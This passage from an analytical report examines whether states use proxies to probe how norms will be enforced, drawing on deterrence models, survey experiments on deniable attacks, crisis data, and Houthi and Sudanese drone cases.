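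Milder penalties for proxy use also make it harder to infer from a deniable breach how enforcers would treat an open one. Suppose half of the firm enforcers would punish direct use but overlook proxy use. After six unpunished proxy uses, the chance that the enforcers would punish direct use if they attributed it is still about 34%, compared with 4.5% if all firm enforcers would punish both. This difference matters to any sponsor except one that plans to keep using proxies.

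### Where the assumptions might fail

The illustration assumes that escaping attribution once does not affect the chance of escaping it again. This may overstate or understate what the sponsor learns from unpunished attacks. If attribution depends only on whether investigators know the proxy's supply route, the sponsor learns no more from six unpunished attacks than from one, and the chance that enforcers are firm stays at 37.5%. But each attack also leaves wreckage or code that investigators can compare with the last. If the chance of attribution rose by ten percentage points with each attack, the sponsor would learn as much from four unpunished attacks as from six in the table. Baliga and colleagues also rely on independent signals when they extend their model to simultaneous attacks.

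Firm enforcers may not punish every attack they attribute. Hybrid CoE, a research centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats, describes states targeted by proxies as caught between responding in proportion and holding back to avoid escalation (2025). If firm enforcers punished only half of the proxy attacks they attributed, the sponsor would need about thirteen unpunished attacks to learn as much as it would from one direct use. Enforcers may also respond secretly. The Council on Foreign Relations lists options such as disrupting proxy networks and sharing intelligence with allies without public attribution. The sponsor might notice its losses, but a third government would see no response.

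Weak enforcers may bluff, because a government that suspects a test has a reason to punish early to look firm. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) includes a similar case, in which a weaker type of defender gains by sending a costly signal unless it has committed itself beforehand. In the illustration, a single punishment proves that the enforcers are firm, but it proves much less if weak enforcers bluff. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, found that a defender's signals about its ability to retaliate can deter an attacker in some cases and lure it into attacking more in others.

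The illustration also treats the enforcers as one body, but a norm usually has many enforcers, which may have to agree before they act. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) combines a model of signalling with voting rules to study group deterrence. The voting rule can matter a great deal. If ten governments must be unanimous and each is independently 90% likely to favour punishment, they will all agree only about 35% of the time. If any one of them can act alone, punishment is almost certain. When a group that requires unanimity does not punish, a sponsor can infer that at least one member was unwilling, but not what the others would do alone.

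The weakest assumption may be that the proxy obeys. A sponsor can limit its risk by stopping early only if the proxy stops when told. If the proxy quietly does less than it was told to, the sponsor may mistake the lack of a response for tolerance. Disorder can also suit the sponsor. Chatham House (2026) notes that the messiness of Russia's cyber proxies creates confusion about who did what and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. But if enforcers hold back because they are confused, the sponsor learns little about whether they are firm.

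Perhaps no one is running these operations as careful tests. CEPA (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Western models of deterrence presume an adversary that weighs risks carefully, whereas Russia's intelligence services reward initiative over restraint. Officers can present even exposure as proof that their work matters. If that is right, operations would expand whether the response was weak or strong, so their expansion would not be evidence that Russia was learning from the responses.

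### Limited attacks by a state that already knows the answer

A sponsor may also use a proxy because it is already convinced that the enforcers are firm. In *The Shadow of Deterrence*, Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) ask why capable states fight in the "gray zone", below the threshold of war. A state may choose limited methods simply because they are effective and require few resources. Or it may prefer to use more force but fear escalation, in which case deterrence is partly working. Their model distinguishes the two cases by predicting that only a deterred state should hold back more where the threat of war is greater.

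*Rethinking Deterrence in Gray Zone Conflict* (Delafield, Fishbein and colleagues, 2022), an essay for E-International Relations, concludes that NATO's deterrent threat has restrained Russia, at least in part. Across 82 Russian interventions between 1994 and 2018, Russia acted less intensely against NATO members. Where the deterrent threat was stronger, Russia turned from special forces to cyberattacks and election interference. The essay also contrasts Estonia, a NATO member that suffered cyberattacks in 2007, with Georgia, a non-member that Russia attacked with conventional forces in 2008. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because the dispute with Estonia was over a statue and the dispute with Georgia was over two breakaway regions.

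The pattern across NATO members and non-members does not show that Russia was probing, because Russia knew in advance which countries belonged to NATO. Comparing the two groups cannot show whether Russia was also adjusting to how other states had responded before.

Researchers can use formal models to work out what pattern to look for and to find faulty arguments, such as the idea that hiding behind a proxy makes gathering information less risky. The models cannot establish that any government reasoned this way, and readers cannot draw conclusions about real sponsors from the figures in the illustration until someone estimates attribution and punishment rates from actual cases.

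Even a successful prediction may not establish what caused the event. In January 2022 Delafield and colleagues warned that Ukraine's growing ability to counter limited attacks might push Russia towards a larger war, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion the following month. The invasion fits their argument, but Russia had other possible reasons to invade.

### Deterrence by denial

All the models of retaliation above depend on the defender's willingness to punish, which a probing state wants to find out. Maass (2025), in *Legal Deterrence by Denial*, argues that international law should rely less on threats of punishment. States choose gray-zone methods precisely where the victim does not want a war, so permission to retaliate by force would change little. Sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, and only a small minority of the world's states imposed them even after Russia invaded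 Ukraine.

Maass would instead use law to make such operations more expensive and less likely to succeed. States would define "gray zone aggression" as the use of unarmed means against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence. They would make its methods, such as cyberattacks and sabotage, international crimes, so that the people who carry them out risk arrest and sponsors have to pay them more. They would also share intelligence and police work across borders.

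If this worked, a sponsor would have less to learn from a probe. Hackers who cannot get into a network fail whether or not the victim was willing to retaliate. Arrests are a less clear case because a government still has to decide to make them, and a sponsor could test that willingness too. Maass accepts that an arrest punishes the individual, but argues that many arrests together raise the sponsor's costs and reduce its chances of success.

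The proposal has limits as a defence against proxies. A definition confined to unarmed means would cover hackers but not a militia that uses drones. Maass also acknowledges that China, Russia and Iran may refuse to take part, which would leave many of the people concerned out of reach. Maass suggests starting with regional agreements. Sharing intelligence could weaken deterrence if it helped governments detect more attacks without identifying the attackers, an improvement that had this effect in Baliga and colleagues' model.

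## Experiments and crisis data on how targets respond to deniable attacks

Probing through a proxy makes sense mainly if a proxy's attack draws a milder penalty than one by the sponsor's own forces. Many writers on proxy war assume that it does, and researchers have tested this in two ways. Some run survey experiments in which people read about an invented attack and choose a response, with details such as who attacked varied at random. Other researchers compare how governments responded in real crises. The experiments better isolate the effect of using a proxy, but their participants have nothing at stake.

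### West Point cadets and an attack in Somalia

Sukin and Hedgecock surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets read about an armed or cyber attack on American forces in Somalia that caused twelve casualties, four of them American soldiers. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. Each cadet then picked one response: an armed strike, a cyber operation or sanctions, each aimed at either a state or the insurgents; a public denunciation; or no response.

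Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as escalation if its target or its means were more overt than those of the attack. Striking Iran after an attack by insurgents it sponsors is escalation, and so is answering a cyberattack with an armed strike. In the experiment, 27.5% of cadets escalated after an attack by insurgents and 13.5% after an attack by the Iranian army. The difference between cyber and armed attacks was larger, with 40.7% escalating after a cyberattack and 5.0% after an armed attack.

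This result comes partly from the coding. Nothing on the list was more overt than an armed strike on a state, so cadets who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army could not be coded as escalating, whatever they chose. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge that even cadets who answered at random would seem to escalate more after deniable attacks, so they compare the real answers with random ones for the group that Iran sponsors. The table adds the same comparison for the Iranian army, with an estimate of 27% that assumes half of those cadets read about a cyberattack.

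| Attack | Would escalate if choosing at random | Did escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian army, armed | 0% | 0% |
| Iranian army, cyber | 29% | about 27% |
| Iranian-sponsored group, armed | 29% | 9% |
| Iranian-sponsored group, cyber | 43% | 54% |

For armed attacks, the increase in escalation from 0% to 9% means little, because cadets could not escalate in the first case and few chose to in the second. For cyberattacks, escalation roughly doubled when the attacker was a proxy, and the greater number of escalatory options would explain only about half of that increase. The cyberattack results are therefore some evidence that cadets escalate more readily against proxies, although even an armed strike on the insurgents alone counted as escalation.

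Sukin and Hedgecock defend the short list by arguing that real escalation also has an upper limit. That is true, but a real government could answer an armed attack by hitting more targets or sending a larger force, options the cadets did not have. The finding held when the researchers used narrower measures of the target alone or the means alone. However, these measures have the same ceiling, since someone attacked by a state cannot escalate by choosing a state as the target.

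A sponsor probably cares more about whether it is attacked itself than about whether the response exceeds the original attack, and the results on this are much clearer. When the Iranian army attacked, 27% of cadets chose an armed strike on Iran, compared with 7% when an Iranian-sponsored group attacked. Doubt about the group's ties to Iran does not explain the difference, since 71% of the cadets who read about the group thought those ties were strong.

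The cadets still wanted to retaliate when a proxy attacked, but against the sponsored insurgents. After adjusting for the cadets' backgrounds and opinions, Sukin and Hedgecock found that support for military action, armed or cyber, against a state was about 32 percentage points lower when the attacker was the insurgent group instead of the Iranian army. Support for military action against any target was about five points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

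In their written explanations, several cadets said that hitting the group would deter further attacks with less risk of a war with Iran. One did not want to hold Iran accountable "just yet" but favoured stronger action if it carried on. If governments think as this cadet did, a mild first response could mislead a state planning a series of probes. That was only one cadet's answer, though, and the experiment did not include a second attack.

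The experiment has other limits. It used a single scenario, with an attacker that the United States could plausibly bomb. Cadets tend to be more hawkish than civilians, and they will not be making decisions about attacking Iran for many years, if ever.

### Blame and denial

Scott Williamson's *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* (2023) reports experiments in three surveys. As Sukin and Hedgecock summarise them, people blamed a state less when it acted through a proxy, but they were as willing to use force against proxies as against their state sponsors. This fits what the cadets did. It also suggests that a sponsor benefits from using a proxy even when no one would have attacked it in response.

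A state can also deny an attack by its own forces. Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, tested whether such a denial helps when the evidence contradicts it. Respondents from representative samples of the American public read that foreign warships had sunk two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf, and all of them saw evidence of who did it. Some then read that the accused country's foreign minister had claimed responsibility, and the others that the minister had denied it.

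In the scenario for the first experiment, which had 954 respondents, independent observers said the ships looked Iranian. Iran's denial reduced support for escalation by nearly 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Support for an airstrike fell by 22% and support for war by 19%, and support for sanctions and public condemnation also fell. The second experiment, with 477 respondents, replaced Iran with Qatar, which has friendlier relations with the United States, and the effect of the denial was about 50% larger.

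The third experiment returned to Iran and gave its 492 respondents much stronger evidence of Iranian responsibility. They read that sailors had recognised the ships, that satellite images showed them coming from Iran, and that foreign intelligence and independent journalists had linked the order to Iran's leaders. The effect of the denial shrank to about three points, which fell short of the threshold Bloch and McManus had set in advance for calling it a real effect. Among the individual policies, only the small declines in support for condemnation and sanctions were statistically significant. Those are the penalties governments are most likely to use when a breach of a norm does not justify force.

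Bloch and McManus also asked why a denial helps. In the first two experiments, the main reason was doubt about who was responsible. People who read a denial also felt less insulted and worried less that failing to respond would hurt America's reputation. Even in the third experiment, the denial made people less certain that Iran was responsible.

The experiments compared a denial only with an open admission, not with silence or an ambiguous statement. This is a weakness because a government that boasts of sinking tankers may provoke people more than one that says nothing, so boasting could account for part of the 14-point difference. The weaker effect in the third experiment is probably due to the stronger evidence, but that experiment also used a different sample, surveyed ten months later, which could also explain the result.

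Costantino Pischedda and Andrew Cheon looked for a similar effect in 2023 and did not find it. In their experiment, as Bloch and McManus describe it, an explosion hits a NATO base and Russia either claims or denies responsibility. Whether Russia claimed or denied it had no significant effect on Americans' support for an airstrike or a war against Russia.

Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, varied the certainty of attribution, the attack's means, its effects and how long it took to discover. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack. Covertness, meaning uncertain attribution or late discovery, reduced support the most, for physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) likewise reports that, among 2,025 Americans, support for retaliating against a cyberattack was lower when its attribution was less certain.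 Support also depended on whom they suspected and which political party they identified with.

### Why the experiments disagree

The same two researchers concluded in 2023 that covertness reduces support for retaliation, and in 2026 that deniability makes escalation more likely. These conclusions are compatible because the studies measured different things. In 2023 they varied how sure the victim was about who had attacked, and measured support for retaliation. In 2026 they named the attacker in most versions, and measured whether each response went further than the attack. By that measure, a cyber operation that did the same damage to Iran would count as restraint after an armed attack by the Iranian army, but as escalation after an armed attack by an Iranian proxy.

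Pischedda and Cheon's result may conflict with Bloch and McManus's because the studies chose different attackers. Bloch and McManus expect denials to matter less when the attacker is powerful, since many people will think the losses from fighting it would be too great whether or not it admits the attack. If hardly anyone wants to bomb Russia, a denial cannot reduce support for bombing by much. A statistically insignificant result also does not prove that there was no effect. But if the attacker's power explains the conflict, deniability protects strong states less than weaker ones, because their strength already discourages retaliation.

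Strong evidence nearly cancelled the benefit of a denial, yet the cadets spared Iran despite believing that its ties to the insurgents were strong. This difference is harder to explain. Perhaps a denial and a proxy protect a state in different ways. A denial works largely by creating doubt, and once that doubt is gone, the victim can retaliate only against the state that attacked. A proxy gives the victim another target, so even a government that is sure of the sponsor's role can retaliate against the militia, say that it has responded, and avoid a larger war.

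A probe is useful only if the target suspects the sponsor. If deniability limited retaliation only by creating doubt about who was responsible, a probe clear enough to be informative would also be dangerous for the sponsor. The cadets' answers suggest that a state using a proxy can be widely suspected and still avoid the harshest retaliation. However, no experiment has compared the two explanations directly, and the evidence for them comes from different scenarios and different kinds of respondent.

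### Victims and bystanders

Most governments that might enforce a norm are not the victims of any particular breach. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, tested whether victims and bystanders draw different conclusions from the same evidence. They told 402 American adults about a terrorist attack with hundreds of casualties, either in their own country or abroad. In the scenario, intelligence agencies and the media suspected an invented group, the Sons of Freedom, which either claimed responsibility or did not.

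When nobody claimed the attack, 51% of respondents who read about an attack on their own country blamed the group with at least some confidence, compared with 34% of those who read about an attack abroad. There was no significant difference when the group claimed responsibility. Pischedda and colleagues think anger is part of the reason, because angry people feel more certain and want someone to blame. About 33% of respondents in the victim country named anger as their main feeling, compared with 20% of the others. But respondents reported their feelings after naming a culprit, so blaming the group may have made some of them angry.

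Some real cases resemble this. After attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman in 2019, the United States blamed Iran, while Japan and Germany said the evidence was insufficient. The Trump administration had tried hard to persuade both countries, so it is less likely that they simply lacked the American intelligence. They may also have had diplomatic reasons to sound unconvinced.

If the pattern holds for proxies, deniability reduces enforcement by other countries more than it reduces retaliation by the victim. That would considerably help a state probing a norm, since sanctions and condemnation depend on countries that were not attacked. The experiment covered only who had carried out the attack, not which government might have been behind the group.

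### How governments responded in real crises

The evidence from real crises is less favourable to sponsors. Wilkenfeld, Murauskaite and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation Management in Gray Zone Crises*, examined 369 crises between 1963 and 2015. In 81 of them, the state that started the crisis, the challenger, acted through a proxy. The researchers counted an actor as a proxy only if there were signs that the challenger had some control over its goals or methods, such as close consultation shortly before the crisis began. Proxies could be other states, but nearly all were non-state groups.

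| How the crisis began | Crises | Target responded with violence | Target attacked the challenger at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger acted itself, without violence | 150 | 29% | 41% |
| Challenger acted itself, with violence | 138 | 58% | 81% |
| Proxy acted without violence | 10 | 50% | 10% |
| Proxy acted with violence | 71 | 79% | 68% |

Targets responded violently in 75% of the crises that began with a proxy and 43% of the others. The gap is partly because proxies opened with violence more often, in 88% of their crises compared with 48%. If challengers that acted themselves had opened with violence as often as proxies did, and targets had responded to each kind of opening at the same rates as before, the 43% would have been about 54%, leaving a gap of some 21 points. Wilkenfeld and colleagues controlled for several other differences, including the gravity of the threat, the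 strength of the two sides and whether they had a long-running conflict. They estimated that using a proxy raised the probability of a violent response by 22 points, or by 18 points among crises that began with violence.

Murauskaite (2024), in *Key Factors in Crisis Escalation*, a summary of this research, concludes that targets respond to proxies with more violence whether or not the proxy's first act was violent. But the evidence on non-violent first acts is thin, because there were only ten such cases and targets responded violently in five of them. A few different decisions would have erased the contrast.

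The last column of the table matters most to a sponsor. After a violent opening, the target attacked the challenger in 68% of the proxy cases and 81% of the direct ones. It left the challenger entirely alone in eight of the 71 proxy cases and one of the direct ones. Wilkenfeld and colleagues call this result inconclusive because their statistical model did not fit the data well enough. Even if the difference is real, targets still attacked most of the sponsors in these proxy cases.

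### Why proxy crises may look worse than proxy attacks

Part of the violence may come from the proxies themselves. Murauskaite argues that they have fewer options than the states they face, so they turn quickly to disproportionate violence, such as attacks on civilians. A proxy may also be fighting for its survival when its sponsor is not, and it tends to feel less bound by norms. The survey experiments cannot detect this, because they describe the same attack with the same casualties regardless of who carried it out. A sponsor planning a limited breach has to consider that its proxy might go further.

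But sponsors may also use proxies in disputes that were already more dangerous. The first reason Wilkenfeld and colleagues give for using a proxy is to add forces to an existing conflict. A government already at war with its neighbour is likely to answer any attack with violence, so the danger would explain the use of proxies rather than result from it. Controlling for long-running conflicts helps, but it does not show how close the two sides were to fighting on the day before the crisis. There may also be an opposite bias, because the researchers expect sponsors to prefer proxies when their vital interests are not at stake.

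A more serious problem for judging the risk of a probe is that the data include only events that became crises. Suppose that states make 100 attacks through proxies and 100 with their own forces. Targets ignore 80 of the proxy attacks and respond violently to 15 of the 20 that become crises. They ignore ten of the direct attacks and respond violently to 39 of the 90 that become crises. A researcher who looked only at crises would find that targets responded violently to 75% of the proxy attacks and 43% of the direct ones, as in the real data. Across all attacks, however, the risk of a violent response would be 15% for a proxy attack and 39% for a direct one.

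These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many proxy attacks targets ignore. They show only that the crisis data are consistent with proxies being either more dangerous or much safer than direct attacks. The data also leave out sponsors that were never identified, because researchers could not have classed a group as a state's proxy if nobody had established that the state was behind it. Those sponsors were the most likely to escape punishment.

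Wilkenfeld and colleagues describe their work as a "brush clearing effort" with limited data, and they did not study what the challengers intended. So the 81 cases may include some probes, but probably also many attempts to win a war or overthrow a government. A target might respond to those more harshly than to a small breach of a new norm.

### The price of a probe

Both the experiments and the crisis data show that acting through a proxy does not stop the victim from retaliating. If a proxy protects the sponsor, it does so mainly because the retaliation falls on someone else. How much it protects the sponsor is very uncertain. The share of cadets who wanted to bomb Iran was about a quarter as large after an attack by a proxy as after one by Iran's army. In the crises that began with violence, sponsors were attacked about five-sixths as often as states that had acted themselves. Using a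 proxy makes probing much safer for the sponsor if the cadets' responses are the better guide, but only slightly safer if the crisis data are, and in that case the sponsor may also lose the proxy.

A small probe may be closer to the cadets' scenario, because it would be an isolated incident rather than part of a war, and the sponsor would choose a target that could overlook it without serious harm. But Murauskaite observes that the early stages of a crisis are often the most volatile, because each side is only starting to learn the other's limits. A probing state would be acting during those early stages.

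These studies also focus on retaliation, usually by force. They give much less attention to the condemnation, sanctions and prosecutions that make up most enforcement of norms. The closest evidence is from Bloch and McManus, whose respondents were less willing to condemn or sanction a country that denied an attack. The effect was small when the evidence against the country was strong, and the study did not involve a proxy.

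None of this research tests how people or governments react when an adversary breaks a norm on AI, and experiments on military AI have covered other questions. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China on what affects public support for using autonomous weapons. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) studied how much Americans trust military AI and how much they blame drone operators when a mistake kills civilians.

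The available results do not show whether people would care that an attacker had used a forbidden kind of AI. An autonomous drone may kill no more people than one with a human pilot, so those who judge attacks by their casualties would see no reason to punish its use more severely. But Hedgecock and Sukin found strong support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack, which suggests that people consider more than casualties. An experiment could test this by describing the same strike to all participants and varying only whether a person or the drone chose the target, and whether a state or its proxy launched the strike.

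## The record on drones

Armed drones were familiar weapons by the time the Houthis first used one in 2016. The United States fired missiles from drones in Afghanistan in 2001. In November 2002 a CIA drone killed an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen itself, and a senior American official praised the strike on television within days. Israel's armed drones were widely known about long before its military censor let the press report on them in 2022. The number of countries with armed drones rose from three in 2010 to more than 40 by 2024, according to figures that ACLED cites.

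Other governments therefore had years to form a view of armed drones before the Houthis flew one, and Iran could learn that view without using a militia. If Iran was testing their reactions, it must have wanted to learn something narrower, such as whether anyone would punish it for giving these drones to a militia or for how the militia used them.

### From ten attacks to more than a thousand

The Houthis announced in February 2017 that they had a drone programme, but they claimed none of the ten attacks they made in 2016 and 2017. In March 2017 weapons investigators published evidence of Iranian technology transfers to Yemen. In January 2018 the UN's panel of experts on Yemen found that Iran had not complied with the 2015 arms embargo because it had failed to prevent the supply of drones and missiles to the Houthis. The following month Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would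 have addressed the finding. In April the Houthis claimed a drone attack for the first time.

The fighting in Yemen explains when the Houthis began attacking openly with drones at least as well as a successful probe does. In such a probe, a few drones might appear, investigators link them to Iran, the Security Council fail to act, and the militia then start attacking openly. Between April and June the Houthis used drones against a west coast offensive by forces backed by the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the first attack they claimed was on Emirati command centres and air defences there. More than 60% of their drone attacks inside Yemen that year were in the two governorates where ACLED places this campaign. The Houthis were also starting to produce drones on a large scale.

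The silence about the first ten attacks also does not show that anyone was worried about foreign enforcement. The Houthis left some later high-profile attacks unclaimed too, and a rival Yemeni faction told the UN panel in 2021 that this made the Houthis' opponents suspect one another.

The Houthis soon began attacking more distant targets. In July 2018 they attacked a Saudi oil facility and Abu Dhabi's airport within four days of each other. In 2019 their drone operations against Saudi Arabia increased more than sevenfold. Nearly half the attacks were on civilian airports, and the Houthis called these retaliation for the coalition's closure of Sanaa airport. That year they unveiled the Qasif-2K, with a range of about 200 kilometres, and the Sammad-3, with a range of about 1,500. By June 2024 ACLED had recorded more than 1,000 events involving armed Houthi drones, which directly killed more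 than 700 people.

This growth was more closely tied to technology and bargaining than to punishment. Houthi drone attacks in Yemen rose by half between 2020 and 2021, after the group began fitting small explosives to cheap commercial drones. A truce in April 2022 stopped the attacks on Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but drone attacks inside Yemen increased because the front lines had stopped moving and both sides turned to fighting from a distance.

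### The attack on Abqaiq

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil sites, at Abqaiq and Khurais. The damage temporarily stopped more than half of Saudi Arabia's oil output and nearly 5% of the world's supply. A UN official later told the Security Council that Saudi authorities had counted at least 18 drones and seven cruise missiles.

The Houthis quickly claimed responsibility. The United States, European powers and Saudi Arabia dismissed the claim and blamed Iran, which denied any involvement, as RNZ (2020) reported. The UN panel on Yemen also rejected the Houthis' claim, because the weapons probably could not have reached the sites from Houthi territory. The version reporters saw in January 2020 said that the Houthis "did not launch the attacks", but the published version, which USIP's *U.N. Report* reproduces, calls them "unlikely to be responsible". The Washington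 Institute, a think tank, concludes from the same evidence that the attack could not have come from Yemen. American analysis of one drone's debris also indicated that it had been about 200 kilometres north-west of Abqaiq shortly before the strike, whereas Yemen is to the south.

The panel's finding rules out a launch site but doesn't identify the attacker. Iranian forces could have launched the weapons from Iran, or a militia could have done so from Iraq. ACLED calls it a joint Houthi-Iranian attack, but if the panel is right, the Houthis' main contribution was to claim it. That claim may still have been useful to Iran, since it was believable at first because the Houthis had been attacking Saudi airports and oil facilities for months. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, a suspect that often attacks gives cover to other suspects in the same way.

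The United States responded by imposing sanctions on Iran's central bank and sending troops and air defences to Saudi Arabia, but it did not openly use force against Iran. According to the Crisis Group, which monitors conflicts, the United States argued in early 2020 that the panel's report supported its accusation, and warned that a UN embargo on arms sales to Iran would expire that October. The Security Council rejected an American proposal to extend the embargo, and it lapsed.

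If a state struck Abqaiq to test the response, it learned that several powerful governments would blame it within days on incomplete evidence, but that none would openly bomb it. That result might be expected to encourage another attempt. The Houthis kept attacking Saudi oil sites, but no attack of similar scale followed in the next few years. Perhaps one success was enough to make the threat credible, or perhaps Iran became more cautious after an American drone killed its general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad in January 2020. Because so many explanations are possible, the lack of a second attack on that scale is weak evidence about whether the first was a test.

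### What investigators could learn from the wreckage

To trace a weapon, investigators record the serial numbers and makers' marks on its parts, then ask each manufacturer who bought them. They ask each buyer the same question until one doesn't answer or has no record of the sale. They also compare the design with weapons whose origin they already know.

The UN Secretariat took most of a year after Abqaiq to conclude that the weapons were of Iranian origin. In December 2019, UN officials said they could not yet confirm that the cruise missiles or the parts they had inspected were Iranian. By June 2020 they had established that manufacturers had exported the drones' ignition coils to Iran in 2016 and the missiles' pressure sensors in 2018. Iran replied that its government did not have to monitor the sensor. The drones' engines resembled an Iranian model, BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported, and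 other parts matched those in an Iranian drone reportedly found in Afghanistan. According to the Crisis Group, Iran's foreign minister said the United States had coerced the Secretariat into relying on forged documents.

This finding did not settle whether the transfers violated Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal and restricted Iranian arms exports from 16 January 2016. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Illicit Arms Transfers Do Not Justify U.S. Snapback*, the Secretariat did not say that they had, perhaps in some cases because it could not tell whether they came before or after that date. It had the same difficulty dating the transfer of ballistic missiles that the Houthis later fired at Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

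Later seizures at sea gave investigators whole shipments to examine instead of debris. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* covers more than 800 missile and drone parts from seizures in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. In a shipment from June 2025, the investigators could link only 5% of the parts to Iranian production, according to The Jerusalem Post. The parts carried the marks of companies from at least 16 countries and territories, including Germany, Japan and the United States, and some were counterfeit. The labels were better evidence of a link to Iran because they used Iranian names for the missiles, such as "358" for one the Houthis call the Saqr. Codes on the labels also showed which part belonged to which weapon, probably as instructions for assembly. Some of the electronics were less than two years old, so Iran was not sending only old stock.

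Evidence of this kind can show that a weapon came through an Iranian supply network, and sometimes roughly when, but not who chose a target or whether anyone in Tehran knew about an attack beforehand. The nearest thing to evidence that Iran directed attacks is in the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2024), which describes joint operations centres in Iraq and Lebanon where the Houthis and Iran's other allies coordinated military action. Coordination could mean that Iran issued orders, or that the Houthis told their partners what they had already decided.

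Tracing weapons also provides less evidence about Iran as the Houthis build more of their own. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2021) still believed that they made their drones in Yemen. XCEPT, a research programme on conflict, reports that they now make many of their weapons there from parts that arrive through a scattered network across the Indian Ocean. In November 2026 the Security Council moved to cut off supplies of civilian components and chemicals that the Houthis use in drones and missiles, according to Kossaify's *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile* (2026). It also asked for two more experts to join the four on the panel, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions* (2026).

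### Attacks on shipping

Before their campaign against shipping, the Houthis attacked Yemen's own oil exports. ACLED reports that they had long treated the country's oil infrastructure as a "red line" because attacking it would hurt their reputation. In October and November 2022, after talks over oil revenue failed, they warned oil companies to stop exporting and then launched a few drones at tankers and terminals. The drones did little damage, but exports stopped, which cost the Yemeni government more than $1 billion in ten months. Foreign governments unanimously condemned the attacks, and the Yemeni government designated the Houthis a terrorist group.

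The Houthi attacks of 2022 look more like a probe than the first drone attacks do. The Houthis already had the weapon, had held back because they feared the reaction, and began with a few attacks that did little harm. A year later they were attacking international shipping. But they had an obvious reason to attack in 2022, since they wanted the oil money to pay public salaries, and before 2021 there had been too little of it to fight over. ACLED's account doesn't show that Iran proposed the attacks.

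After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the Houthis fired first at Israel, then at ships they linked to Israel, and later at American and British warships. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen calls this a phased escalation and counts at least 134 attacks on vessels by mid-2024. The Security Council demanded in January 2024 that the attacks stop, and the United States and Britain began bombing Houthi targets two days later, but the attacks continued.

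Drones were less effective than missiles at hitting commercial ships. Naval forces intercepted 75% of the drones the Houthis sent against them, but only about 16% of the missiles. ACLED argues that hitting ships was secondary to frightening shipping companies and making navies use up expensive interceptors, and that because drones rarely caused damage, they also limited the harm to the Houthis' reputation. If so, the Houthis were paying attention to how others would judge them. But a group that wants to limit the backlash may do this even when it already knows what the backlash will be.

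The United States began bombing the Houthis much more heavily in March 2025, and in May the two sides agreed to a ceasefire mediated by Oman. The Houthis stopped attacking Israel and international shipping after a peace plan for Gaza took effect in October.

They resumed in 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. The Houthis fired on Israel in March and Saudi Arabia in July, and announced a blockade of Saudi ports and ships. The Saudi-led coalition responded to the attacks on shipping with air strikes on the port of Hodeidah (Arab News, *Saudi-led Coalition Forces in Yemen strike Houthi sites as conflict flares*, 2026). In September the Houthis seized the port of Mocha and advanced down the coast (Alashray, Brunnstrom and Choukeir, *Houthis advance along Yemeni coast, threaten Saudi oil exports*, 2026). By early October the coalition said it had recaptured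 key areas around the Bab el-Mandeb Strait at the mouth of the Red Sea (PBS News, *Saudi-backed coalition forces Houthis from several areas around key strait*, 2026). On 30 November the Houthis said they had offered Saudi Arabia a seven-point ceasefire but had not yet received a reply (Hürriyet Daily News, *Houthis offer ceasefire proposal to Saudi Arabia*).

During these months the Houthis treated the United States and Saudi Arabia differently. In September they promised to respect the 2025 ceasefire and leave American ships alone, but reserved the right to attack Saudi ones, according to Ynet's *US-Houthi talks focus on Red Sea shipping and Bab el-Mandeb* (2026). They were not simply stopping where the response was firm and continuing where it was soft, which would be strong evidence of probing. American bombing in 2025 had been very firm, but Saudi Arabia was also bombing them. They had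 a separate quarrel with Saudi Arabia over its blockade of Houthi-held Yemen, and a deal with the United States that they stood to lose.

### Drones for Sudan's Rapid Support Forces

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that has fought Sudan's army since April 2023, have also acquired drones, and the UAE is accused of supplying them. The evidence is less direct than in Iran's case. In January 2024 the UN's experts on Sudan said there were credible accusations that the UAE was sending weapons to the RSF through an airfield in eastern Chad. The UAE said its flights carried humanitarian aid. In 2025 Amnesty International identified Chinese guided bombs among the RSF's weapons, of a type that drones can drop, and concluded that the UAE had almost certainly re-exported them. The UAE called the allegation baseless.

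The RSF began with small commercial drones that dropped mortar rounds, and later used long-range ones. In May 2025 drones struck Port Sudan, the army's wartime capital, hundreds of kilometres from the RSF's positions. Sudan blamed the UAE and broke off relations with it. The International Court of Justice had just dismissed Sudan's case against the UAE under the Genocide Convention. It found that it manifestly lacked jurisdiction because the UAE had never accepted its authority over disputes under that treaty, so it did not rule on the accusations.

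The UAE had little reason to use the RSF to test whether others would enforce an arms embargo. UN investigators had already accused it of breaking the embargo on Libya, where Chinese-made drones were used to support its ally Khalifa Haftar in 2019, and it had faced few consequences. If the accusations about Sudan are true, the UAE probably expected few consequences there too. The weapons helped the RSF fight a war against Sudan's army, which was using Iranian and Turkish drones.

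### Drones over European airports and bases

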